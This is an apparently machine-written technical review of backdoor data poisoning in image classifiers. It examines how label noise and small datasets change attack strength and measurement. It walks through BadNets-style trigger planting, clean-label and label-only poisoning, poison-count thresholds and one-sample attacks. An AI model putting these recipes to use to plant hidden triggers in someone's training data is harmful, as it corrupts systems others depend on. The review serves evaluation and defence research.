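# How label noise and small training sets change the learning of backdoors

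## Define the attack and the measurements

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. When the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker picked in advance. On every other input it behaves normally. Attackers usually plant the rule by data poisoning, which means slipping altered samples into data that someone else will train on. Researchers have studied these attacks since 2017, mostly on image benchmarks with tens of thousands of carefully labelled examples. But many real training sets have only a few hundred or a few thousand samples, or contain many wrong labels from hurried annotators and automatic tools. Either condition can change how easily a model learns the backdoor, and can also distort the usual measurements so that a model seems to have a backdoor when it has none.

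### How a patch becomes a rule

Supervised training starts from inputs $x_i$, each with a label $y_i$ that is meant to be the right answer. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the model's prediction $f_\theta(x_i)$ is from the label, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss over all $n$ samples small:

$$\text{average loss} = \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

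The formula doesn't distinguish true labels from false ones. All samples count equally in the average, but *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) points out that the usual training updates give more weight to samples that the model currently gets wrong.

The standard example of a backdoor is the attack on a handwritten-digit classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The now common form of the attack works as follows on a ten-class dataset like this one.

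1. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner, and a target label, say 7.
2. The attacker copies some randomly chosen training images and adds the bright pixels to each copy.
3. The attacker labels every copy 7, whatever digit it shows, and puts the copies into the training set.
4. Someone trains the network in the ordinary way. On untouched images the shape of the digit predicts the label. On the copies only the corner does, so the network can lower its loss on both groups by using the shape when the corner is dark and the corner when it is bright.

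Gu and colleagues first checked that the corner is always dark in the original images. In their own experiments, the attack made a network label one source digit as one target digit, and they tested all 90 possible pairs. The poisoned networks gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered images. Their accuracy on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points below the 99.5% of an unpoisoned network, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor.

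The attacker in those experiments was also the trainer, and in some runs Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or batch size before training converged. An attacker who can only change the data has less freedom, but the attack apparently still works. Tsipras and colleagues repeated it with a standard training procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that 75 poisoned images were enough.

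### Who controls the labels

Adding the trigger to an image of a 3 and labeling it 7 is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker changes the label as well as the image. Anyone who looks at the image can see that the label is wrong.

A clean-label attack avoids the mismatch by adding the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class. Adding the trigger alone rarely works well. When Tsipras and colleagues put it on a quarter of the images in one class (1,250 of them), the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. If a network can already predict the label 7 from the shape of a 7, learning the trigger does little to reduce the loss. They therefore distorted the images slightly, making them hard for a network to classify but still recognizable to a person. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half the classes.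 NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that clean-label poisoning typically needs more samples but rests on a more realistic assumption about what an attacker can do.

An attacker can also change only the training labels, which is called a label-only attack. One example is the FLIP method of Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) stresses that the images in such an attack reach the victim unaltered. Crowd-sourced annotation can give a malicious third party this access to the labels.

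### What to count

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs, not already of the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. With $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger, Tsipras and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

The condition on the right excludes test images that already belong to the target class. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic study of image triggers, defines ASR over a fully triggered test set and states no such exclusion. With ten equal classes and 7 as the target, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of zero under the definition above but 10% under the one in *SoK*, because it correctly labels every triggered 7 as a 7.

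Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. Papers should report it with every ASR figure, because a model that answers "7" to every input has an ASR of 100% but is useless to both the attacker and the victim. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy.

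Learning speed measures how soon the loss on a group of samples falls during training, or how many poisoned samples a model is trained on before ASR rises.

The size of the attack has two measures, and they come apart as soon as the dataset changes size. The poison count is the number of poisoned samples. The poisoning rate is their share of all training samples. If the planted samples replace existing ones, the conversion looks like this:

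| Size of training set | Poison count at a 1% rate | Rate with 75 poisoned samples | Rate with 500 poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 7.5% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 0.15% | 1% |

A claim that an attack weakens on a smaller dataset has no clear meaning until its author states whether the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned samples stayed fixed. Suppose the large set has 50,000 samples and the small one has 1,000. At a fixed rate of 1%, the large set contains 500 poisoned samples and the small one contains 10, so the attack may weaken only because ten examples are few. At a fixed count of 500, half of the small set is poisoned, which would wreck most models and which any inspection would catch. In experiments that vary rate and count separately, the count is mostly the better predictor. The issue is easy to overlook because much of the evidence comes from datasets of similar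 size. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, over 73% of defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or the digit set MNIST, and the most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%.

Two conventions make poisoning rates harder to compare. First, some attackers add samples instead of replacing them, and studies then calculate the rate differently. The 2023 study of triggers by Abad and colleagues divides by the size of the original set, while *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) divides by the total number of clean and poisoned samples. Adding 500 images to 50,000 gives nearly the same rate either way, but adding 500 to 1,000 gives 50% by the first method and 33% by the second. Second, clean-label studies often give the rate within the target class. For example, 6% of one CIFAR-10 class is 300 images, or 0.6% of the whole set. The maximum rate over the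 whole set falls as the number of classes grows, so poisoning every image in one of CIFAR-100's hundred classes gives only 1%.

### Where wrong labels can fall

Label noise means wrong labels that arise without an attacker, and the noise rate $\tau$ is the share of labels that are wrong. The simplest form of label noise is symmetric noise. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines it for $c$ classes as noise in which a label stays correct with probability $1-\tau$ and changes to each of the other classes with probability $\tau/(c-1)$. At 20% noise and ten classes, a label has about a 2.2% chance of changing to any particular wrong class.

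Real annotators confuse some classes more than others, which makes the noise class-dependent. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) uses an extreme case in which label $k$ becomes $k+1$ with a fixed probability. Such noise can do more damage than symmetric noise at the same rate, because all the mislabeled examples in a class get the same wrong label. That wrong label outnumbers the right one once the rate passes 50%, whereas under symmetric noise with ten classes, this happens only past 90%.

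Noise can also depend on the input itself, as when annotators misread blurred digits but label sharp ones correctly. Both simpler models ignore this, since they give every sample of a class the same chance of each error, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) states formally.

A dirty-label backdoor has the same mathematical form as input-dependent noise, because the label is wrong when the trigger is present and right when it is absent. One attack by Gu and colleagues used the same map from $i$ to $i+1$ as the class-dependent example above, but applied it only to images with a bright corner. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the deliberate errors from the accidental ones.

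The effect that accidental label errors can have on a backdoor depends on which samples they hit. For example, a training set might have 50,000 images in ten equal classes, with 500 dirty-label poisoned samples drawn from the nine non-target classes and 20% symmetric label noise.

*Noise affects only samples without the trigger* when the attacker delivers final labels, for instance by contributing finished image-label pairs to a public collection. All 500 poisoned samples keep the target label, 7. Around 9,900 of the other samples have wrong labels, and about 990 of those are labeled 7 without having the trigger, roughly twice the number of poisoned samples.

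*Noise only on the poisoned samples.* After the attacker releases the poisoned samples, they go through a careless labelling step and then join an older set whose labels someone has checked. About 100 of the 500 poisoned samples lose the target label and 400 keep it. This case is probably the rarest in practice, but it is useful for isolating the effect in an experiment.

Label noise can affect both clean and poisoned samples when every label goes through the same error-prone process. In an experiment, this can depend on whether labels are randomly flipped before or after a dirty-label poisoning step. Flips after poisoning can change any label, while flips before it leave noise only in the clean samples, because the attack overwrites the labels of the samples it poisons.

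In practice, noise on both groups often means that the victim's own annotators label the planted samples, so the attacker doesn't control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. A dirty-label attack fails here, because competent annotators will label a triggered 3 as a 3, and the sample will train the network to ignore the trigger. A clean-label attack still works, though it loses the planted samples that annotators mislabel by accident. That loss could exceed the general noise rate, since the strongest clean-label attacks rely on images that are hard to classify. This is an inference, because Tsipras and colleagues didn't measure annotators' error rates, and they kept their distortions mild enough that all the images they inspected still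 matched their labels.

### What to compare against

A high ASR means that the model puts triggered inputs in the target class, but poisoning may not be the cause. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested this by running triggered inputs through models trained on unpoisoned data. Their main case was SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. When the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, the language model BERT put 25.46% of triggered inputs in the target class, and an older recurrent network put 47.59% there. When the trigger was a rewriting in the style of poetry, lyrics, Shakespeare or the Bible, the figures were between 79% and 85%. With a BadNets-style fixed-pattern trigger, the figure was only 8.92% without poisoning, compared with 100% with it.

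One reason is that a rewritten sentence can be unlike anything in the model's training data. Another is that rewriting sometimes changes the true sentiment, which makes the "attacked" answer correct. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) also reports an ASR of up to 45.65% on a clean model with optimised image triggers.

Shen and colleagues therefore propose reporting the difference between the poisoned model's ASR and the unpoisoned model's. This is the right control, but they take the absolute value, which would count a poisoned model with a *lower* ASR as a successful attack. The difference should keep its sign. A high baseline also limits how large the difference can be. With BERT and the Bible style, ASR rose from 79.98% to 94.70%, a gain of 14.72 points when only about 20 were possible. It seems best to report both ASRs so readers can see how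 much the baseline limited the gain.

For noisy or small training sets, the unpoisoned model must train on the same noisy labels or the same few samples. A baseline trained on a large clean set would greatly overstate the attack's effect. Suppose someone trains a digit classifier on 50 images, five per class, and tests it on 900 triggered images of digits other than 7. The classifier is poor and assigns 270 of them to class 7, so its ASR is 30% without any attack. An attacker then adds five triggered images with the label 7, and ASR rises to 45%. The trigger may not account for all 15 points, because 7s now make up 10 of 55 training labels instead of 5 of 50, which by itself pushes a weak classifier further towards 7. If the poisoned model also assigns 42% of the same images to class 7 *without* the bright-corner trigger, the trigger contributes about 3 points, and most of the rise comes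 from the unbalanced training set. A test on few data therefore needs to compare the poisoned model's results on triggered inputs with its results on untriggered inputs, as well as with the unpoisoned model's results.

Chance also affects the results more in sets this small. The outcome can change with which five images the attacker picked, which labels the noise flipped and how the network's parameters were initialized, so a single run is weak evidence. Abad and colleagues repeated every configuration of their 2023 study five times, training 11,120 backdoored models and 60 clean ones in total. Five repetitions are a reasonable minimum, provided that each one draws new poisoned samples and new label errors rather than only restarting the training.

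Test labels have to be clean even when training labels are noisy. With 20% symmetric noise in a ten-class test set, a perfect classifier would have a measured clean accuracy of 80%. It would also have a measured ASR of about 2.2% without any backdoor. If the target class is 7, a fifth of the real 7s are mislabeled, so they aren't excluded as target-class inputs. They count as successful attacks when the model correctly classifies them as 7.

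## Predict the effect of noise and sample size before training

Label noise can weaken a backdoor by erasing some of the attacker's labels. But it also damages the labels that teach a model to use natural features, such as the shape of a digit, and those features compete with the trigger. A small calculation can show how far these effects cancel. It is an illustration, not a published result, and omits most of what makes deep networks complicated.

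### A trigger against one natural feature

Take two classes, one of which is the attacker's target. A natural feature $s$ equals $+1$ on every input of the target class and $-1$ on every other input. A variable $t$ equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies these by weights $a$ and $b$, adds them up and converts the score into a probability:

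$$\Pr(\text{label} = \text{target}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(a s + b t))}$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the natural evidence and $b$ is the weight of the trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to inputs from the non-target class and gives them the target label. A non-target input with the trigger scores $b-a$, so the model assigns it to the target class when $b > a$.

Suppose the clean samples have symmetric label noise at rate $\tau$ and there is no shortage of data. The best fit then reproduces the label frequencies in each group of inputs. Since a share $1-\tau$ of the clean target-class inputs have the right label,

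$$a = \ln\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$$

This is 4.60 at 1% noise, 1.39 at 20% and 0.41 at 40%. Without noise, $a$ would grow until regularisation, a penalty on large weights, stopped it.

The value of $b$ depends on whether the poisoned labels are noisy too. If they are, a share $1-\tau$ of the triggered samples keep the target label. The score $b-a$ must equal $\ln((1-\tau)/\tau)$, which is $a$, so $b$ settles at $2a$. The model still assigns triggered inputs to the target class, but with only 80% probability at 20% noise and 60% at 40% noise. If the poisoned labels are exempt from noise, every triggered sample has the target label and $b$ grows until regularisation stops it.

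ASR depends only on which class scores highest, so it is 100% in both cases at any noise rate below 50%. The model therefore predicts that, with unlimited data and no penalty, neither symmetric noise nor the poisoning rate affects ASR.

Noise does change how many poisoned samples the attacker needs once there is a penalty. Add $\lambda b^2/2$ to the total loss, and let $k$ of the $m$ poisoned samples still have the target label after noise. If clean samples greatly outnumber poisoned ones, $a$ barely moves, and setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero shows that the attack succeeds exactly when

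$$k - \frac{m}{2} > \lambda a$$

The left side is the number of target labels among the poisoned samples minus half the number of poisoned samples. The right side is the natural evidence multiplied by the penalty. Noise can shrink either side, depending on which labels it affects. The table gives the break-even poison count for $\lambda = 10$, with $k$ at its expected value. The value 10 is arbitrary, so only the ratios between counts are meaningful. The last column keeps 1% noise on the clean labels so that $a$ stays finite.

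| Noise rate | Noise on all labels | Noise only on clean samples | Noise only on poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | 92 | 94 |
| 20% | 46 | 28 | 153 |
| 40% | 41 | 8 | 460 |

Label noise on clean samples greatly reduces the number of poisoned samples the attack needs, because the trigger has less competition to overcome. That number rises sharply if the noise affects only the poisoned samples. When noise affects both groups, the weaker competition outweighs the loss of poisoned labels in this model, and the break-even count falls by more than half as noise increases from 1% to 40%.

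The penalty also affects whether the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the dataset. If the trainer adds a penalty of fixed size to the total loss, the attacker needs the fixed counts above. If the trainer adds it to the average loss, as is common, $\lambda$ in effect grows with the dataset, and the attacker needs a fixed share of the data. Algebra can't determine which case better describes deep networks. Answering that requires the experiments on poison count and rate covered later.

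### Few poisoned samples make luck matter

Those break-even counts use the expected number of surviving labels. With only a few poisoned samples, the actual number can be far from it. Ignoring the penalty, a two-class attack fails when fewer than half of the poisoned samples keep the target label, which has probability

$$\sum_{k < m/2} \binom{m}{k} (1-\tau)^k\, \tau^{m-k}$$

At 40% noise, the chance that most of the poisoned labels are changed is about 32% with 5 poisoned samples and about 6% with 50, with another 4% chance of an exact tie at 50. At 20% noise, it is about 6% with 5 samples and negligible with 50. For a given noise rate, the risk depends only on the number of poisoned samples, so at a 1% poisoning rate it is much larger in a dataset of 500 samples (5 poisoned) than in one of 5,000 (50 poisoned). An attacker whose labels are exempt from noise does not face this risk.

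Having more classes helps the attacker because the wrong labels are spread across more of them. With ten classes and 40% noise, a poisoned sample has a 60% chance of keeping the target label and about a 4.4% chance of getting each other label. In expectation, the target stays the most common label on triggered samples until the noise rate reaches 90%, when all ten labels are equally common. Even with 5 poisoned samples at 40% noise, another label outnumbers the target only about 5% of the time and ties with it another 10% of the time.

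Natural evidence also survives noise better with ten classes than with two. The log-ratio between the right label and any particular wrong one is 3.58 at 20% noise and 2.60 at 40%, compared with 1.39 and 0.41 for two classes. So the attacker benefits less from the weakening of this competing evidence than the two-class table suggests.

All of this assumes symmetric noise. Under class-dependent noise that changes labels from $k$ to $k+1$, a trigger meant to produce a 7 would produce an 8 once the noise rate passed 50%.

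### Room for a second rule

The logistic model has a weight set aside for the trigger, but a real model may or may not have room to learn one. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes this room as memorization capacity, which is defined relative to a classifier that is right on all natural data. It is the number of separate groups of unnatural inputs that a model of the same type could label in any way while still agreeing with that classifier on natural data. Unnatural inputs are those that occur with probability zero.

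Their main theorem covers two-class problems in which the trigger doesn't change an input's true class. If the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one, a successful attack exists. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success, which requires some model to fit every clean and every poisoned label.

The capacity of linear classifiers can be positive or zero, depending on the natural data. If inputs have $d$ coordinates but natural data vary in only $s$ directions, the capacity is at least $d-s$, and the attacker can use any direction in which the data do not vary, such as a corner pixel that is always dark in images of handwritten digits. If natural data instead fill a solid convex region around the origin, the capacity is zero, because any tilt of the boundary changes the classification of some natural inputs.

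The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are empty, because a random direction is nearly empty when the space has many more dimensions than the data use. Manoj and Blum proved that a random trigger works with high probability if $d$ is at least of order $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure and $\gamma$ is the distance between natural inputs and the decision boundary. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) lowered this requirement to order $(s+\log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2$.

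Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result without the all-or-nothing definition in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. They treated a trigger as a fixed shift added to the input and bounded the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs. The bounds depend on the poisoning rate, the direction and length of the shift, and the distribution of clean data. When clean data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the most effective direction for the shift is the one in which the data vary least. When clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a shift of any length in that direction succeeds given enough data and a fixed poisoning rate.

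Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the direction of the trigger's shift on 100 simulated points, with a poisoning rate of 20%. Over 20 repetitions, error on triggered inputs was lowest when the shift was at right angles to the line between the class centres. They also varied the brightness of a small square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, with a poisoning rate of 5%. As the square's pixel value rose from 1 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, the share of triggered images classified as the target label rose from 51% to 99%.

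Clean accuracy also rose, from 82% to 93%. This makes sense if a network can barely detect the faint square, because a poisoned image is then effectively an ordinary image with a wrong label. So whether poisoned images act as a backdoor or as label noise depends partly on how well the model can detect the trigger.

### What changes with the size of the dataset

The theorems disagree about what an attacker needs as a dataset grows, mostly because they hold different things fixed.

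In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the sufficient poison count is of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated failure rate on triggered inputs and VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that the model type can label in every possible way. The number of clean samples doesn't appear. A vast clean dataset therefore gives no protection in this theory, however small the poisoned share becomes. A small one gives none either, but it does remove the guarantee of good *clean* accuracy, which needs a clean set of a similar order.

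The theorem's sample count is of little practical use because it is sufficient but can be far larger than necessary. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs and a VC dimension of 3,073. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the formula gives around 61,000 poisoned samples before any constants, which is more than the whole training set. Tsipras and colleagues needed 75 with a real network.

Wang and colleagues' bound uses the poisoning rate $\rho$ instead. The error on triggered inputs is at most $r/\rho$, ignoring a term that vanishes for a well-chosen trigger. Here $r$ is the model's average error on data like its poisoned training set, and it falls as the number of training samples $n$ grows. Wang and colleagues give a shrinkage rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for simple estimators with two input dimensions. Assuming a constant of 1, so that $r = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the bound at a 1% poisoning rate is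 0.45 with 50,000 samples and 3.2 with 1,000. If the largest possible error is 1, the bound guarantees nothing for the smaller set.

At a fixed poison count $m$, the same upper limit on error becomes $\sqrt{n}/m$, which grows with the dataset. The error itself can still be small, so a higher limit does not show that the attack gets weaker. Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed as the poisoned share shrinks towards zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm.

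They show that, for Gaussian data and a fixed rate, the trigger must lengthen in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, or about 25% between 1,000 and 50,000 samples. The increase is slow partly because their definition of success requires the poisoned model's errors to be of the same order as a clean model's error. A clean model trained on few samples makes many errors itself, so the definition is easier to meet when data are scarce.

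### A race between the trigger and the features

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) follows the training of a two-layer network. Each image is a set of patches. One patch contains one of $K$ equally common natural features, others contain random noise, and the attacker overwrites a noise patch with the trigger. Li and Liu compare learning to a race between features. Each natural feature appears in about $n/K$ of the $n$ training samples and the trigger appears in $m$ samples, so the trigger behaves like one more feature with its own frequency.

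If natural features have strength 1 and the trigger has strength $v$, their early-training approximation gives

$$\frac{\text{time to learn the trigger}}{\text{time to learn the features}} \approx \frac{n}{K\, m\, v^3}$$

With 100 natural features and a 1% poisoning rate, a trigger of strength 1 takes as long to learn as the features, and a trigger twice as strong takes an eighth of the time. Their theorem guarantees high clean accuracy and high ASR when $m v^2$ is much larger than $n/K$. For a given trigger strength, this is a condition on the poisoning rate, and how high the rate has to be depends on how varied the natural data are. A dataset with many rare features is easier to attack than one in which a single feature identifies the class.

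Taken literally, the condition predicts that training set size makes no difference at a fixed rate, as long as there are enough samples to learn the natural features. Li and Liu's own experiment on MNIST digits doesn't fit this prediction. At a 2% rate, ASR was about 1% with 2,000 or 4,000 training images, 84% with 6,000, and 99% with 8,000 or 10,000.

The poison count explains much more. Li and Liu call an attack successful above 95% ASR. In every dataset of 4,000 to 10,000 images, the lowest successful rate they tried amounted to 160 to 200 poisoned images. But the count doesn't explain everything, and more clean data seem to have helped the attack. With 200 poisoned images, ASR was over 99% in the datasets of 4,000 and 10,000 images but only 69% in the dataset of 2,000. With 160, it was 96% in the dataset of 4,000 and 3% in the dataset of 2,000.

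Training length is probably part of the reason. Li and Liu kept the other settings the same, so a network trains on more images per epoch, or pass through the data, when the dataset is larger. At a 4% poisoning rate, the attack took 28 epochs to succeed with 4,000 images and 14 with 10,000. By then the network had trained on about 4,500 poisoned images in the first case and 5,600 in the second, counting repeats.

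This can't fully account for the smallest set, though. One of the other runs succeeded only at epoch 64, so the network with 2,000 training images presumably trained for at least that long. With 200 poisoned images, it would have processed poisoned examples more than 12,000 times. Perhaps a network trained on so few images can memorize the poisoned ones by their individual details and rely less on the trigger. The experiment doesn't test this, and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

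### One poisoned sample can be enough

An attacker can also make up for having few poisoned samples by making them much stronger. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned sample is enough under some conditions. The attacker picks a random direction, places a single sample far out along it and gives it the target label. At test time the attacker adds a multiple of that sample to an input.

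For a linear classifier, the proof compares the forces that act on the model's weights along the chosen direction. A clean sample of length at most $R$ has little overlap with a random direction in a high-dimensional space. Let $\kappa$ be an upper limit on that overlap, measured as the cosine of the angle. Each clean sample then pulls with a force of at most $\kappa R$, and in the worst case all $n$ of them pull against the attacker. The poisoned sample wins if its length is more than

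$$\frac{1}{2}\left(n\kappa R + \sqrt{n^2\kappa^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

where a larger $C$ means weaker regularisation. For large $n$ this is about $n\kappa R$. With images of 3,072 values each, $\kappa = 0.075$ for 1,000 images and $\kappa = 0.09$ for 50,000 each leave a failure probability of about 3%. The required length is then about 75 times the longest clean image in the small dataset and about 4,500 times in the large one. If the attacker knows an empty direction, the required length falls to $1/\sqrt{C}$ and the size of the dataset drops out.

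In practice, clean samples don't all pull in the same direction, and Peinemann and colleagues found that much shorter poisoned samples worked. On two-class versions of several standard datasets, one poisoned sample produced a perfect backdoor on average across ten random splits of the data. For CIFAR-10 with 50,000 images, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean image, but the pattern added at test time was about four times that length. They didn't study whether anyone would notice such inputs.

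### Which theorems allow wrong labels

None of these theorems covers wrong labels on the poisoned samples, and only two cover them on the clean ones.

| Theory | Wrong labels on clean samples | Wrong labels on poisoned samples | Attacker's requirement as the dataset grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum | No | No | Fixed poison count |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | Fixed rate and a slightly longer trigger (Gaussian data) |
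| Li and Liu | No | No | Fixed rate for a given trigger strength |
| Peinemann and colleagues | Yes | No | One sample, with length up to proportional to $n$ |

None of the theorems here applies as stated when a victim's own annotators label all the data. Some of the arguments extend informally to that case, and the extensions mostly agree with the logistic model.

Wang and colleagues define the learner's goal as estimating the probability of each label given the input. With 20% symmetric noise, that probability is 0.2 or 0.8 instead of 0 or 1, and the bounds still hold. Noise then affects the bounds only through $r$, since noisy labels generally make the probabilities harder to estimate from a small sample. Peinemann and colleagues bound each clean sample's influence by its length, whatever its label, so even a completely mislabeled clean set wouldn't stop the attack. But the attack relies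 on a single sample, and in a two-class problem with 40% noise on all labels, the model would learn the opposite of the intended rule from that sample 40% of the time.

If Li and Liu's analysis is extended to symmetric label noise, wrong labels would cancel part of the early training signal from each feature, leaving a fraction $1-2\tau$ of it at noise rate $\tau$. The model would take about 1.7 times as long to learn natural features at 20% noise and 5 times as long at 40%. If noise also affects the poisoned labels, learning the trigger slows by the same factor, so the order in which the model learns the trigger and the natural features doesn't change. If noise doesn't affect the poisoned labels, the model learns the trigger much faster relative to the natural features. This extension covers only the early phase of training and isn't part of Li and Liu's proof.

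Manoj and Blum's framework is harder to extend because it requires a model that fits every label. A learner that instead picks the model with the fewest errors, and must give all triggered inputs the same label, would choose the majority label among the poisoned samples, so the binomial calculation applies again. A learner that can memorize individual samples could fit the erased labels too, and then the framework no longer predicts the learner's answer on a *new* triggered input.

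Noise also makes one of their warning signs less reliable. They show that, under certain conditions, enough poisoned samples make it impossible to separate the training data perfectly with a required safety margin. Failure to separate the data with that margin therefore suggests an attack, but accidental label errors can cause the same failure.

### Where real networks depart from the assumptions

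Li and Liu's assumptions are the furthest from practice. Their proof requires $nP^2K$ to be much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$, where $n$ is the number of training images, $P$ is the number of patches in each image, $K$ is the number of features, and $d$ is the number of values in each patch. Even with 2,000 images, three patches and a single feature, every patch would need far more than 300 million values, while a whole MNIST image has 784. The proof also assumes that the trigger is exactly perpendicular to every natural feature and that training changes only the first of the two layers. The race is still a useful way to think about training, but the theorem doesn't apply to networks of ordinary size.

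Peinemann and colleagues' result for ReLU networks, the common type that sets negative internal values to zero, assumes very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. It also assumes the network has no bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer. Without bias terms, doubling an input doubles the output, and the proof uses this property to amplify a weak imprint at test time. The guarantee doesn't extend to networks with bias terms, which lack this property, though a similar attack might still work on them.

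Manoj and Blum acknowledge that their theorem on detecting backdoors doesn't automatically cover neural networks, because arguments based on the VC dimension fail to explain why these networks do well on unseen data. The same objection seems to apply to their count of poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues don't assume a particular model type, but their result includes an error term $r$ that is often unknown for a deep network.

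The logistic model has only two weights, so it can learn only how often each label occurs in a group of inputs, and individual wrong labels average out. A large network trained for long enough can also fit the wrong labels one by one. Its response to a trigger may then depend on what it learned first and when training stopped. Loss curves can measure this, but these formulas can't predict it.

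## Compare how fast triggers, clean samples and wrong labels are learned

A network usually learns a strong trigger first, then the natural features of clean samples, and wrong labels last. The order depends mostly on how much the samples in each group have in common.

Each training update adds up the gradients, or pushes on the parameters, from a batch of samples. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains that gradients from samples with a shared pattern and label add up, while those from noisy samples conflict and may largely cancel early in training. With ten classes and 20% symmetric label noise, the shape of a 3 still appears with the right label 36 times as often as with any particular wrong one. To fit a mislabeled 3, the network has to use details peculiar to that image, such as a stray stroke. By contrast, hundreds of triggered images have the same bright corner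 and the same label, so their gradients add up strongly.

The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a sample's label. An untrained ten-class network gives every label about 10%, for a loss of 2.3. If a network has learned the classes perfectly at 20% noise but memorized nothing, it minimizes its average loss by giving the right label 80% and each wrong one 2.2%. Its loss is then 0.22 on correctly labeled samples and 3.8 on mislabeled ones. In this idealized case, the loss on mislabeled samples therefore rises before it falls as the network memorizes them.

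### Networks memorize wrong labels last

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. A small version of the Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing. The loss took longer to start falling than with true labels but then fell quickly. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, but more slowly as the noise increased.

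In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomized. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, and then declined. The networks had learned the real classes first and fitted the random labels afterwards.

Arpit and colleagues also measured how many epochs a network needs to fit its whole training set. Adding samples increased this number much more when some images were random pixels than when all were real. Wrong labels, which this experiment didn't use, probably have a similar effect, because each extra mislabeled sample must be memorized, while an extra clean sample mostly repeats patterns the network already knows. With only a few hundred samples, the network may therefore memorize the wrong labels soon after it learns the classes, leaving only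 a short period when loss separates mislabeled samples from clean ones.

A network can learn the classes despite heavy label noise if it has enough data. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports test accuracy above 90% on MNIST with 100 randomly labeled examples for every clean one. If those random labels were uniform over the ten digits, the right label made up about 10.9% of the labels in each class and each wrong one 9.9%. That difference is hard to detect in a small sample, and Rolnick and colleagues found that training needed more data as the share of correct labels fell. If the noise left the labels of triggered samples unchanged, the trigger would be a far more consistent signal than any natural feature in such a dataset.

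Later work examined the inner layers of networks that memorize. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that networks trained on random labels still learned useful features, and fitted the labels only in their last layers, when trained with data augmentation (random changes to the images, such as crops). *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that a probe on the inner layers of networks trained on shuffled labels could predict true labels better than the networks themselves. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) still describes networks as often learning simple structure before noise. These results concern natural features, but they suggest that a network trained on wrong labels could also learn to detect a trigger.

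### Networks learn strong triggers first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues directly measured how fast networks learn triggers. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a WideResNet (a common type of image network) on each version, and plotted the average loss on clean and triggered samples. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on triggered samples than on clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of them, the loss on triggered samples was almost zero after two epochs.

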